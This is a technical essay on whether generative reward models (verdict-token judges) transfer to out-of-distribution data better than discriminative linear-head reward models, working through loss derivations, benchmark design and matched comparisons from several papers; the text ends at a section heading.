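# Out-of-distribution transfer of generative and discriminative reward models

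## The two kinds of reward model and what counts as out of distribution

A reward model takes a prompt and a language model's response and gives the response a score that estimates how good it is. Developers use reward models because the qualities they want from a chatbot are hard to write down as a formula, and a training run produces more responses than human raters could read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use reward models after training. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a system generates n responses to one prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

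Reward models have two main designs. A discriminative reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by a linear head, a single row of weights that turns the network's internal state into one number. A generative reward model keeps the output layer and produces its judgment as text, sometimes after a long written analysis. Several papers report that generative models lose less accuracy than discriminative ones on data unlike their training data, and Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) treat this as a general property of the design in their survey of the field, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. The claim is hard to test because the two designs differ in several respects at once, and "unlike the training data" covers largely unrelated changes.

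### From preference pairs to a judgment

Both designs usually learn from preference pairs. In the standard procedure, described in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes two responses to the same prompt and a human annotator picks the better one. Each example consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Some projects ask annotators how strongly they prefer one response, or have them rank four or more at a time. Others replace the annotators with a strong language model. For example, GPT-4 supplied the judgments for UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 general instruction-following pairs used throughout this literature.

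Annotators often disagree, which limits the accuracy any reward model can reach on human-labelled test sets. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit at 60 to 70% for two widely used sets, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

A discriminative model reads the prompt $x$ and one response $y$, and computes a hidden representation $h_{x,y}$, a long vector that summarizes the text so far. The linear head $u$ turns this vector into a score:

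$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$$

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and describes paired comparisons of any kind. It sets the probability that the chosen response $y^+$ beats the rejected response $y^-$ to $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

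$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so the scale has no fixed zero. A score of 1.3 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

A generative model in its simplest form reads an instruction $c$, the prompt and both responses in one stretch of text, and predicts the next token. That token is the verdict, "A" or "B". Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with the annotator's choice $v$ as the correct continuation:

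$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} = -\log \pi(v \mid c, x, y_1, y_2)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the language model assigns to a token. A reasoning judge writes an analysis before the verdict token. If its developers have analyses for it to imitate, they add a second term to the loss for the analysis tokens.

An example from Mahan and colleagues shows the difference. The prompt asks for the names of two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The numbers in the table are invented, but the last row follows the published output of one of Mahan and colleagues' trained judges.

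| Model | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | The question with response A; in a separate pass, the question with response B | 1.3 for A, 0.5 for B |
| Generative, without reasoning | An instruction to compare, the question, and A and B together | The letter "A", with probability 0.69 |
| Reasoning judge | The same text | A short analysis, then the letter "A" |

The analysis in that last case begins with a criticism of A for lacking detail. The next point is that B lists three species when the question asked for two, and the final choice is A.

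Suppose the annotator also preferred A. The discriminative model's scores differ by 0.8, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. The generative model gives the verdict token a probability of 0.69, so its loss is also 0.37. These numbers are invented, but the two losses do have the same form. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) points out that when the model chooses between only two tokens, the next-token loss equals $-\log \sigma(z_A - z_B)$, where $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the raw values that the output layer assigns to the two letters. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with those raw values in place of scores. Any difference in how the two models transfer must therefore come from something other than the form of the loss.

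### What "generative" means here

"Generative" has an older meaning in statistics. A generative classifier models the joint distribution of inputs and labels and derives the label by Bayes' rule, while a discriminative classifier models the probability of the label given the input. By that definition, the verdict-token model above is discriminative, because its loss depends only on the probability of a verdict given the text. In this literature, "generative" means that the model judges by producing text, so classical results about the robustness of joint-distribution models do not automatically apply.

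Some training recipes make the distinction less sharp by adding some modelling of the responses themselves to the modelling of verdicts. Wang and colleagues first train their model to write pairs of responses, without preference labels, and then to judge them. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, mix training in judging with training in writing correct solutions.

An implicit reward model scores a response by the probability a language model assigns to it, relative to the probability under an earlier version of the same model. The score is $\beta \log \big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, where $\beta$ is a fixed constant. These scores are a by-product of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Implicit reward models belong to neither of the two kinds because they have no linear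 head and produce no verdict. We can therefore infer little about verdict tokens from findings that implicit reward models transfer weakly.

### Parts that change together

A paper that compares "a generative" with "a discriminative" reward model typically changes most of the following parts in one step.

| Part | Discriminative, as usually built | Generative, as usually built |
|---|---|---|
| Read-out | A new linear head that gives a number | The existing output layer, which gives a verdict token |
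| Input | Pointwise: one response at a time | Pairwise: two responses in one text |
| Instruction prompt | None | A description of the task, often with criteria |
| Written reasoning | None | Often, before the verdict |
| Training method | Bradley-Terry loss | Next-token prediction, reinforcement learning, or no training on preferences at all |
| Inference compute | One pass per response | From one pass to many sampled analyses with a vote |

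In Mahan and colleagues' main comparison, the Bradley-Terry model and the best reasoning judge start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and learn from the same preference pairs, so the comparison is better controlled than those in many papers. But the judge also reads both responses together, follows an instruction prompt, writes out reasoning, learns from its own successful and failed analyses, and takes a majority vote over 32 samples. If the judge does better on unfamiliar data, any of these differences could be the cause.

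The parts that distinguish the two kinds of reward model can be varied separately. The simplest model that Zhang and colleagues train reads one solution at a time, answers whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as its score. Its input and compute are close to those of a discriminative model, but its read-out and prompt differ. Their larger variant makes two further changes by adding written reasoning and averaging the probability of "Yes" over 32 sampled analyses.

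Ranking several responses with a pairwise judge takes repeated comparisons, whereas scalar scores can rank any number of responses at once. The judge's verdict can also depend on which response comes first, a flaw known as position bias. Wang and colleagues work around both problems by comparing each response with a reference response in both orders and averaging the two probabilities.

### Four kinds of shift

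Test data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they do not. Whether a test set is OOD therefore depends on the training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) treat the mathematics part of one benchmark as a new domain for the reward models that they trained on general chat. For those that they trained on another set of mathematics problems, they treat it as familiar material in different words.

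Four changes matter most for reward models, and each can occur without the others:

- *Subject domain.* The topic or task of the prompts changes, as when a model that learned from everyday chat has to judge computer code.
- *Prompt source.* The task stays the same but the prompts come from other users, another platform or another dataset.
- *Response style.* The wording, length, formatting or language of the responses changes while their quality does not.
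- *Response writer.* The prompts stay the same but another language model answers them, with its own habits and its own mistakes.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, give clean examples of two of these. For prompt source, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The same group of annotators had labelled all three sets, so the standard of judgment did not change. A new dataset normally comes with a different standard, and a reward model trained on GPT-4's labels may lose accuracy on crowd votes simply because the crowd has different preferences. For response writer, Lin and colleagues kept the UltraFeedback prompts and generated new responses with two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. RLHF itself causes this kind of shift, because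 it keeps changing the language model whose responses the reward model scores.

Style is the easiest change to make artificially. Razin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish, and kept the original preference labels. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023), an early study, changed the language of the prompts, the responses, or both, and measured each case separately.

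Most published comparisons mix several kinds of shift. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues trained on one of three preference datasets and tested on five others, and they describe the result as a mixture of shifts. A single "OOD accuracy" from such a design averages over these shifts in unknown proportions.

### What the common benchmarks test

Five benchmarks supply most of the OOD figures in the literature. RewardBench, by Lambert and colleagues, has 2,985 prompts in four sections: ordinary chat, chat with trick instructions, safety, and reasoning (code and mathematics). Each prompt comes with a verified better and worse response, and a reward model passes if it scores the better one higher. In many of the ordinary chat items, the better response came from a strong model, such as GPT-4 Turbo, and the worse one from a weak model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, so a reward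 model can pass by recognizing the stronger model's more polished style.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removes most of that cue. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, both right and wrong, with small errors in the wrong ones. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every style of the right response with every style of the wrong one gives nine combinations. In the three *normal* pairings, both responses share a style. In the three *easy* ones, the right response is more embellished, and in the three *hard* ones, the wrong response is. On the hard pairings, Skywork-Reward, a leading discriminative model of the time, scored 46.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

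*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations). The correctness half of PPE takes its prompts from five existing tests whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each answered a sample of the prompts 32 times, and each pair contains a right and a wrong answer from the same model. The models made these errors on their own, so the errors are closer to what a reward model encounters in training than deliberately planted bugs are.

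*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is built in a similar way from harder questions. It has 350 response pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, all written by GPT-4o on questions that it answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. A pairwise judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit if its two verdicts conflict. This rule is sensible, but it is harder on pairwise judges than on scalar models. A scalar model scores each response alone, so its verdict can't change with the order and it gets 50% by chance, whereas a pairwise judge that guesses "A" or "B" independently each time gets 25%.

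*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, which lowers the risk that they were in a model's training data. In five domains the reward model must find the one right response among four, so chance accuracy is 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, tests whether the model treats equally valid answers alike. Malik and colleagues tested generative models in two formats, choosing among the four responses or rating each alone, and reported the better result for each model, which is a small advantage that scalar models do not get.

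### Why raw accuracy misleads

A higher score on a benchmark from another source doesn't by itself show that one kind of model transfers better, because test sets differ in difficulty. Wang and colleagues trained a discriminative model on a broad collection of preference data. It scored 69.3% on held-out data from that collection and 74.1% on RewardBench. This doesn't mean the model works better on unfamiliar material, since RewardBench pairs have verified labels and often a wide gap in quality, whereas ordinary preference data contain many near-ties on which annotators disagree. A drop in score is just as hard to interpret. Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, but RewardBench 2 has more wrong answers per prompt, which alone would lower the score of an equally capable model.

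Researchers in image recognition met the same problem earlier. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate under the shift, although it lost 14 points and the first lost 5. The paper therefore uses *effective robustness*, which is how far a model's shifted accuracy lies above the value predicted from its standard accuracy. The prediction comes from a curve fitted to 78 ordinary models. Papers on reward models often train only a handful of models, which is too few to fit such a curve.

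A simpler measure in the same spirit is the change in the gap. Write $G$ for the accuracy of the generative model and $D$ for that of the discriminative one:

$$\text{change in the gap} = (G_{\text{OOD}} - D_{\text{OOD}}) - (G_{\text{ID}} - D_{\text{ID}})$$

Both models take the same two tests, so a test that is easier for everybody raises $G$ and $D$ together and largely drops out. Two invented studies with identical OOD results show why the second bracket matters:

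| | ID: discriminative | ID: generative | OOD: discriminative | OOD: generative | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 72 | 70 | 80 | 84 | 4 − (−2) = +6 |
| Study 2 | 72 | 78 | 80 | 84 | 4 − 6 = −2 |

In both studies, the generative model leads by 4 points out of distribution. In the first study, it was 2 points behind in distribution, so something about it transfers better. In the second, it was already 6 points ahead in distribution, and its lead shrank by 2 points out of distribution. It still performs better in that study, but its advantage does not come from transfer.

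The measure has three weaknesses. First, a generative model that learns the training data badly can show a positive change just because its accuracy is mediocre everywhere, so the OOD gap needs to be reported as well. Taori and colleagues address the same problem with a second measure, which checks that accuracy under the shift has risen. Second, accuracy differences shrink near 100%. If both models score 99% in distribution, the ID gap is close to zero however much the models really differ. Third, the change combines the noise of four accuracies. With 1,000 pairs per test set and accuracies around 75%, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points and the change in the gap has one of up to about 2.7, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

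The ID half of the formula also assumes that the same data is in distribution for both models. A matched comparison ensures this by giving both kinds the same base model and training data. Without that match, a test set may be ID for one model and OOD for the other. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) re-examined image models that had looked surprisingly robust compared with models trained on ImageNet, the standard image collection. The robust-looking models had been trained on other data, and much of their advantage disappeared once the evaluation controlled for accuracy on several ID test sets, chosen to cover every model's training data. Zero-shot judges, which are language models prompted to judge without any training on preference pairs, raise the same problem. They have no preference training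 data, so another model's ID test is already OOD for them, and a small drop in score from that test to a benchmark may show only that they never specialized.

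## Predicting a verdict token instead of a scalar score

The smallest step from a discriminative to a generative reward model changes the read-out and the input format, and adds no written reasoning. Inside the network, the two read-outs are closely related. A language model's output layer is a matrix $U$ with one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. The raw value for a token is the inner product of its row with the hidden representation, so the generative model's choice depends on

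$$z_A - z_B = \langle U_A - U_B,\; h_{c,x,y_1,y_2} \rangle$$

The discriminative model's choice depends on

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \langle u,\; h_{x,y_1} - h_{x,y_2} \rangle$$

The difference between the two verdict logits and the difference between two scalar scores are both linear functions of hidden representations, so the generative model also uses a kind of linear head. Its weights, $U_A - U_B$, come from pretraining, while the discriminative model's weights, $u$, are a new row. The generative model computes one representation from the instruction and both responses together, whereas the discriminative model subtracts two representations that it computes separately, one for each response.

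### A matched comparison

Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback, a broad collection. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B as base models. Every model went through the data once, with the same learning rate and batch size. The in-distribution test used 1,000 held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback. The out-of-distribution tests were RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, a smaller test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The generative models judged each test pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities.

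| Base model | Test | Discriminative | Generative | Difference | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Unified-Feedback (ID) | 69.3 | 66.8 | −2.5 | |
| 8B | RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 | +5.9 | +8.4 |
| 8B | HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 80.3 | +4.3 | +6.8 |
| 3B | Unified-Feedback (ID) | 68.3 | 65.3 | −3.0 | |
| 3B | RewardBench | 72.8 | 78.8 | +6.0 | +9.0 |
| 3B | HHH-Alignment | 76.1 | 77.2 | +1.1 | +4.1 |

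For the 8B models on RewardBench, the gap changes by (80.0 − 74.1) − (66.8 − 69.3) = 8.4 points. At both sizes, the generative model is worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data, so its lead on RewardBench can't come from being a better judge in general.

Sampling noise is unlikely to produce a change this large, since the sizes of the two test sets imply a standard error of about 2.4 points at most for the change in the gap on RewardBench. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the paper reports one accuracy per model and no spread across runs. On RewardBench's ordinary chat section, the 3B discriminative model scores 86.6% and the 8B one only 80.7%, which suggests that this variation could matter. The generative lead also differs much more between model sizes within individual sections than it does on average. On chat it is 7.9 points at 8B and 1.3 at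 3B, while on reasoning it is 5.0 points at 8B and 10.0 at 3B.

The shared learning rate simplifies the comparison, but it is another possible weakness because a rate that suits one kind of model may not suit the other. Wang and colleagues used twice the rate that Lin and colleagues used for their linear heads, and ten times the rate that Razin and colleagues used.

### Unlabelled responses and label smoothing

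The generative model in the table is only a baseline in Wang and colleagues' paper. Their own model, GRAM, adds a training stage and changes the loss.

In the first stage, the unlabelled one, the model learns to write two responses to each prompt, one after the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log \pi(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$$

The second term makes the model predict one response from another, which should teach it how different responses to a prompt relate. The second stage is the usual training on verdict tokens. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of data in both stages for the main experiments, but ignored the labels in the first.

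In a test on summarization, first-stage training on unlabelled responses improved accuracy, and it helped most when the responses came from the target domain. A model trained only on 5,000 labelled pairs of summaries reached 56.5% accuracy. Adding a first stage on 100,000 unlabelled pairs of general responses raised accuracy to 71.6%. Accuracy was 67.4% when all summarization data was filtered out of the first stage, and 74.7% when the first stage used only summaries.

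The change to the loss is label smoothing, which trains the model to aim for less than full certainty. The correct verdict gets a target probability of $1-\epsilon$ and the wrong one gets $\epsilon$. Suppose the annotator chose A, and write $\Delta = z_A - z_B$. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Because $\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{-\Delta}\sigma(\Delta)$, we can replace $\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ with $\log\sigma(\Delta) - \Delta$. The two $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ terms combine, which leaves

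$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\Delta$$

The first term is the ordinary verdict loss in its Bradley-Terry form, and the second is a regularizer that penalizes a wide margin. Without the regularizer, the loss would keep falling as $\Delta$ grows, so training would push the model towards total confidence in every label. The regularizer gives the loss a minimum at $\sigma(\Delta) = 1-\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where the verdict probability is 0.9.

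The identity holds only if smoothing spreads probability over the two verdict tokens, not the whole vocabulary. A developer could also add $\epsilon\Delta$ to the loss of a scalar model, which has no verdict tokens, with $\Delta$ as the difference between two scores. Wang and colleagues applied smoothing only to generative models, so their experiments don't show whether a discriminative model would gain as much.

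Their results for the 3B model show the effect of each addition separately. The last column compares each version with the 3B discriminative baseline, which scored 68.3% in distribution and 72.8% on RewardBench.

| 3B generative model | ID | RewardBench | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict token only | 65.3 | 78.8 | +9.0 |
| With smoothing | 66.7 | 80.2 | +9.0 |
| With the unlabelled stage | 68.4 | 82.1 | +9.2 |
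| With both (GRAM) | 70.6 | 83.6 | +8.5 |

Both additions raise ID and OOD accuracy by similar amounts. The plain verdict-token model already shows the whole change in the gap. At 8B, the change is 8.4 points for the plain model and 9.9 for the full recipe, a small increase given the noise. The strength of smoothing did trade ID accuracy against RewardBench accuracy at 8B. ID accuracy peaked at 71.9% with $\epsilon = 0.01$, while RewardBench accuracy peaked at 85.1% with $\epsilon = 0.1$, which gave an ID accuracy of 70.4%.

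### Does a harder training task explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues attribute the better transfer of verdict training to its more difficult task. They argue that the Bradley-Terry loss gives a strong signal, and that a capable language model overfits easily when it only has to map a response to a number. In their view, verdict training is noisier because the model has to handle an instruction and two responses in one text, and this extra difficulty pushes it towards solutions that generalize better.

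The generative model's lower ID accuracy is consistent with this account. But if a looser fit to the training data were enough to explain its transfer, a discriminative model with an equally loose fit should transfer about as well. The paper includes two discriminative variants that happen to match the generative baseline's ID accuracy, one with the base model's features frozen and the other with an added regularization loss.

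| Base model | Version | ID | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Discriminative, frozen features | 66.6 | 74.9 |
| 8B | Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| 3B | Discriminative, regularized | 65.6 | 71.2 |
| 3B | Generative | 65.3 | 78.8 |

The generative model leads on RewardBench by 5.1 points at 8B and 7.6 at 3B, even though ID accuracy is nearly equal. A looser fit therefore explains little of the gap. Accuracy on the training pairs would measure fit more directly than held-out accuracy does, but Wang and colleagues don't report it. They trained for a single epoch, which leaves little chance to memorize individual pairs, though a model can still learn patterns peculiar to the dataset.

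The explanation also combines two sources of difficulty, the instruction and the second response. The instruction makes the input longer, but it comes from a fixed template, so only the second response adds variety between examples. If the explanation is partly right, the difficulty probably comes from the pairwise input, and a verdict model that reads one response at a time can be used to test this.

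### A verdict token for one response at a time

Razin and colleagues studied how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward for a different response. They compared this effect in a model that predicts a verdict token and a model with a linear head. The first model has the same design as Zhang and colleagues' simplest "Yes"-or-"No" verifier.

For the linear head, the calculation is short if only the head trains and the rest of the network stays fixed. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss moves $u$ in the direction $h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}$, from the rejected response towards the chosen one. The score of another response $\bar{y}$ to another prompt $\bar{x}$ then changes by

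$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g = \sigma(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+))$. The factor $g$ is close to 1 when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, and close to 0 when it scores the chosen response far higher. The new response enters the formula only through its hidden representation. If the network represents a French translation of the chosen response much as it represents the English original, the step that raises the original's score also raises the translation's.

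The formula for the "Yes" token has the same structure. Write $\bar{h}$, $h^+$ and $h^-$ for the representations of the new, chosen and rejected responses, each followed by the question about correctness. For a small learning rate,

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \approx \eta\, \pi(\text{Yes})\,\big(\gamma^+ \langle \bar{h}, h^+ \rangle + \gamma^- \langle \bar{h}, h^- \rangle\big)$$

where $\pi(\text{Yes})$ is the current reward of the new response. The coefficient $\gamma^+$ lies between 0 and 2, so similarity to a chosen response can't lower the reward through that term. The coefficient $\gamma^-$ lies between −2 and 1. When it is positive, similarity to a rejected response raises the reward, which never happens with a linear head. Apart from this difference, the two read-outs pass on what they learn in the same way, through hidden representations.

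Razin and colleagues then trained all the weights of six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three random seeds for each. They did separate runs on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of mathematics problems with right and wrong solutions. The table gives mean accuracies, with the likelihood-based reward that DPO produces in the last column.

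| Training data | Test | Linear head | "Yes" token | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback (ID) | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH (ID) | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
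| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the "Yes" token and the linear head are practically level on both kinds of OOD data. The gap between them still shifts in the "Yes" token's favor, by 3.9 points for changed wording and 3.3 for new domains, because the "Yes" token starts 3.8 points behind in distribution.

After training on mathematics, the "Yes" token scores 7 points below the linear head on differently written mathematics problems, but 5.8 points above it on chat and code. On chat, though, it scores only 53 to 55%, against 47 to 49% for the linear head, so neither model learned much from mathematics that applied to chat. Each test set also has only 200 pairs, so a single accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points. Extra seeds don't reduce this error because every run uses the same pairs.

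RewardBench's reasoning questions allow a rough comparison with Wang and colleagues' result. Averaged over mathematics and code, Razin and colleagues' "Yes"-token model scores 0.8 points higher than their linear-head model after training on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues' pairwise verdict model outscores its discriminative counterpart by 5.0 points at 8B and 10.0 at 3B. The papers also differ in training data, and Wang and colleagues used 200 times as many pairs. Still, the comparison suggests that predicting a verdict token without pairwise input provides little of the advantage that Wang and colleagues found.

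### Rewards based on the likelihood of a response

The likelihood-based reward in the last column shows how much a read-out can matter. Lin and colleagues compared it with a linear head across three base models and three training sets. The linear head won 52% of the ID comparisons and more than 90% of the OOD ones. They reported that the likelihood reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most across the OOD settings. The linear head also did better in separate tests of new prompts and new response writers.

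The weakness carried over to the chatbots that Lin and colleagues trained. They used each reward to label new response pairs for two further rounds of DPO. After a correction for length, the chatbot trained with the linear head won 13.9% of comparisons with GPT-4, and the one trained with the likelihood reward won 11.1%.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the particular tokens in a response. A training step changes the likelihood reward by a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new response and one in the training response:

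$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) \propto \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+)\,\langle \bar{h}_k, h_l^+ \rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-)\,\langle \bar{h}_k, h_l^- \rangle$$

In this formula, $\bar{h}_k$ represents the text before the $k$-th token of the new response, and $h_l^+$ and $h_l^-$ represent the text before the $l$-th token of the chosen and rejected responses. The coefficient $\rho_{k,l}$ is positive if the tokens at those two positions are identical. If they differ, it can be negative, especially when either token would have been plausible in the other's place, as with synonyms. A language model's probabilities for the next token sum to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "absolutely" less likely.

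In a small experiment, this effect almost completely reversed the likelihood reward's rankings. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "In my view, the answer is yes", and the rejected ones disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". After training, all three kinds of reward ranked these responses perfectly. Razin and colleagues then changed the wording to phrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope". The linear head and the "Yes" token still scored 100%, while the likelihood reward scored about 2%.

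They also proved that, when every response is a single token and the hidden representations stay fixed, the likelihood reward gets exactly 50% accuracy on responses whose tokens never occurred in training. This is because training never changes the reward difference between two such tokens. A linear head can rank these responses correctly if their hidden representations separate good from bad.

An older explanation was that a likelihood reward is harder to learn because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes that visit every point of a graph once. These routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. The likelihood reward distinguished valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of test cases, compared with 98.0% for the linear head, but the same model failed to write any valid routes.

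The order changes under domain shift. After training on UltraFeedback, the likelihood reward scored 73.7% on RewardBench mathematics and 83.0% on code, compared with 51.3% and 75.4% for the linear head. On RewardMATH, both scored 59%. Razin and colleagues leave the cause of this advantage open. Their result is compatible with Lin and colleagues' findings, because those come from test sets that cover chat, question answering and summarization but not code or mathematical reasoning.

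Verdict tokens avoid the weakness that likelihood rewards have with paraphrases. A likelihood reward depends on the probability of the response's own words, which change with every paraphrase. A verdict model uses the same token for a given judgment, whatever the wording or language of the response.

### What could produce GRAM's gap

Wang and colleagues' verdict model transferred better and Razin and colleagues' "Yes" token did not, and the clearest difference between them is that the verdict model takes both responses as input. There is also a theoretical reason this pairwise input might help. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best possible Bradley-Terry reward can depend on how often each response appears in the training pairs. In the ideal case, a pairwise model does not depend on those frequencies.

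Their example has three responses to one prompt and three annotators, each with a consistent ranking:

- Annotator 1 ranks $y_3$ first, then $y_1$, then $y_2$.
- Annotator 2 ranks $y_2$ first, then $y_3$, then $y_1$.
- Annotator 3 ranks $y_1$ first, then $y_2$, then $y_3$.

Two of the three annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and a randomly chosen annotator agrees with each of them with probability 2/3. No set of scores can reproduce the cycle, because scores put the responses in a single order.

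A scalar model still has to settle on some scores. Munos and colleagues found which ones by setting the derivative of the expected Bradley-Terry loss to zero. If both responses in a training pair come from a distribution $\pi$, the best reward satisfies, for every response $y$ that $\pi$ can produce,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

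The right-hand side is the average rate at which $y$ wins against the responses in the sample. The scalar model matches these averages, even when it can't match the individual preferences behind them. Solving the equation for three training sets gives the following scores, on a scale where they sum to zero:

| Shares of $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ in the sample | Average win rates | Best scores | Resulting order |
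|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0, 0, 0 | Three-way tie |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 50%, 46%, 54% | 0, −0.17, +0.17 | $y_3$, $y_1$, $y_2$ |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 54%, 50%, 46% | +0.17, 0, −0.17 | $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ |

The annotators are the same in every row. When $y_1$ is common, $y_3$ gets the highest score because it usually beats $y_1$, so the model ranks it above $y_2$ even though two of the three annotators prefer $y_2$. When $y_2$ is common, $y_3$ falls to last place. The theorem generalizes this example. If the best scalar reward gets even one preference probability wrong, sampling the same responses in different proportions leads to different rewards. A pairwise model can store the value 2/3 for each pair separately, which is correct whatever the proportions, provided that every pair occurs in the data.

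Munos and colleagues add that with limited data or an imperfect network, a pairwise model will also depend on its training distribution, though they expect it to depend less. The theorem is a limited explanation of GRAM's results because it concerns new proportions of familiar responses to familiar prompts, whereas RewardBench has new prompts and responses. It also doesn't apply when Bradley-Terry scores can represent the preferences exactly. Unified-Feedback probably doesn't meet that condition, since it is a broad collection that mixes different standards of judgment, but nobody has measured how much of the 8.4 points this could account for.

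The generative model's ID accuracy was 2.5 to 3 points lower, which counts against the simpler argument that pairwise input helps because two responses are easier to compare side by side. If that were the reason, accuracy should be higher everywhere. The same objection applies to averaging over both orders, which should help on familiar and unfamiliar pairs alike.

The other serious explanation is the starting point of the read-out. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GRAM after only its first, unlabelled training stage. With an input suffix that forced it to answer "A" or "B", it performed comparably to the full model on RewardBench without training on any preference labels. The output layer can evidently produce a usable judgment before preference training begins, whereas a new linear head has to be trained on the labelled pairs first. A model that keeps more of its original judgment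 would plausibly do worse on Unified-Feedback's own labels and better on RewardBench's verified ones, which is the pattern in the data. But Razin and colleagues' "Yes" models also started from a pretrained output layer, and they had no consistent OOD advantage. Five of those six models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so they may have had little judgment to preserve, although Wang and colleagues' 3B model showed the full gap.

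Training two more models on the same 400,000 pairs would help separate these possible causes. The first would put a new linear head on a joint representation of both responses. If it matched the generative model on RewardBench, pairwise input would be the cause. The second would judge single responses with a "Yes" token. If it matched the generative model, that would suggest the cause is the pretrained read-out and its instruction.

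## Adding written reasoning before the verdict

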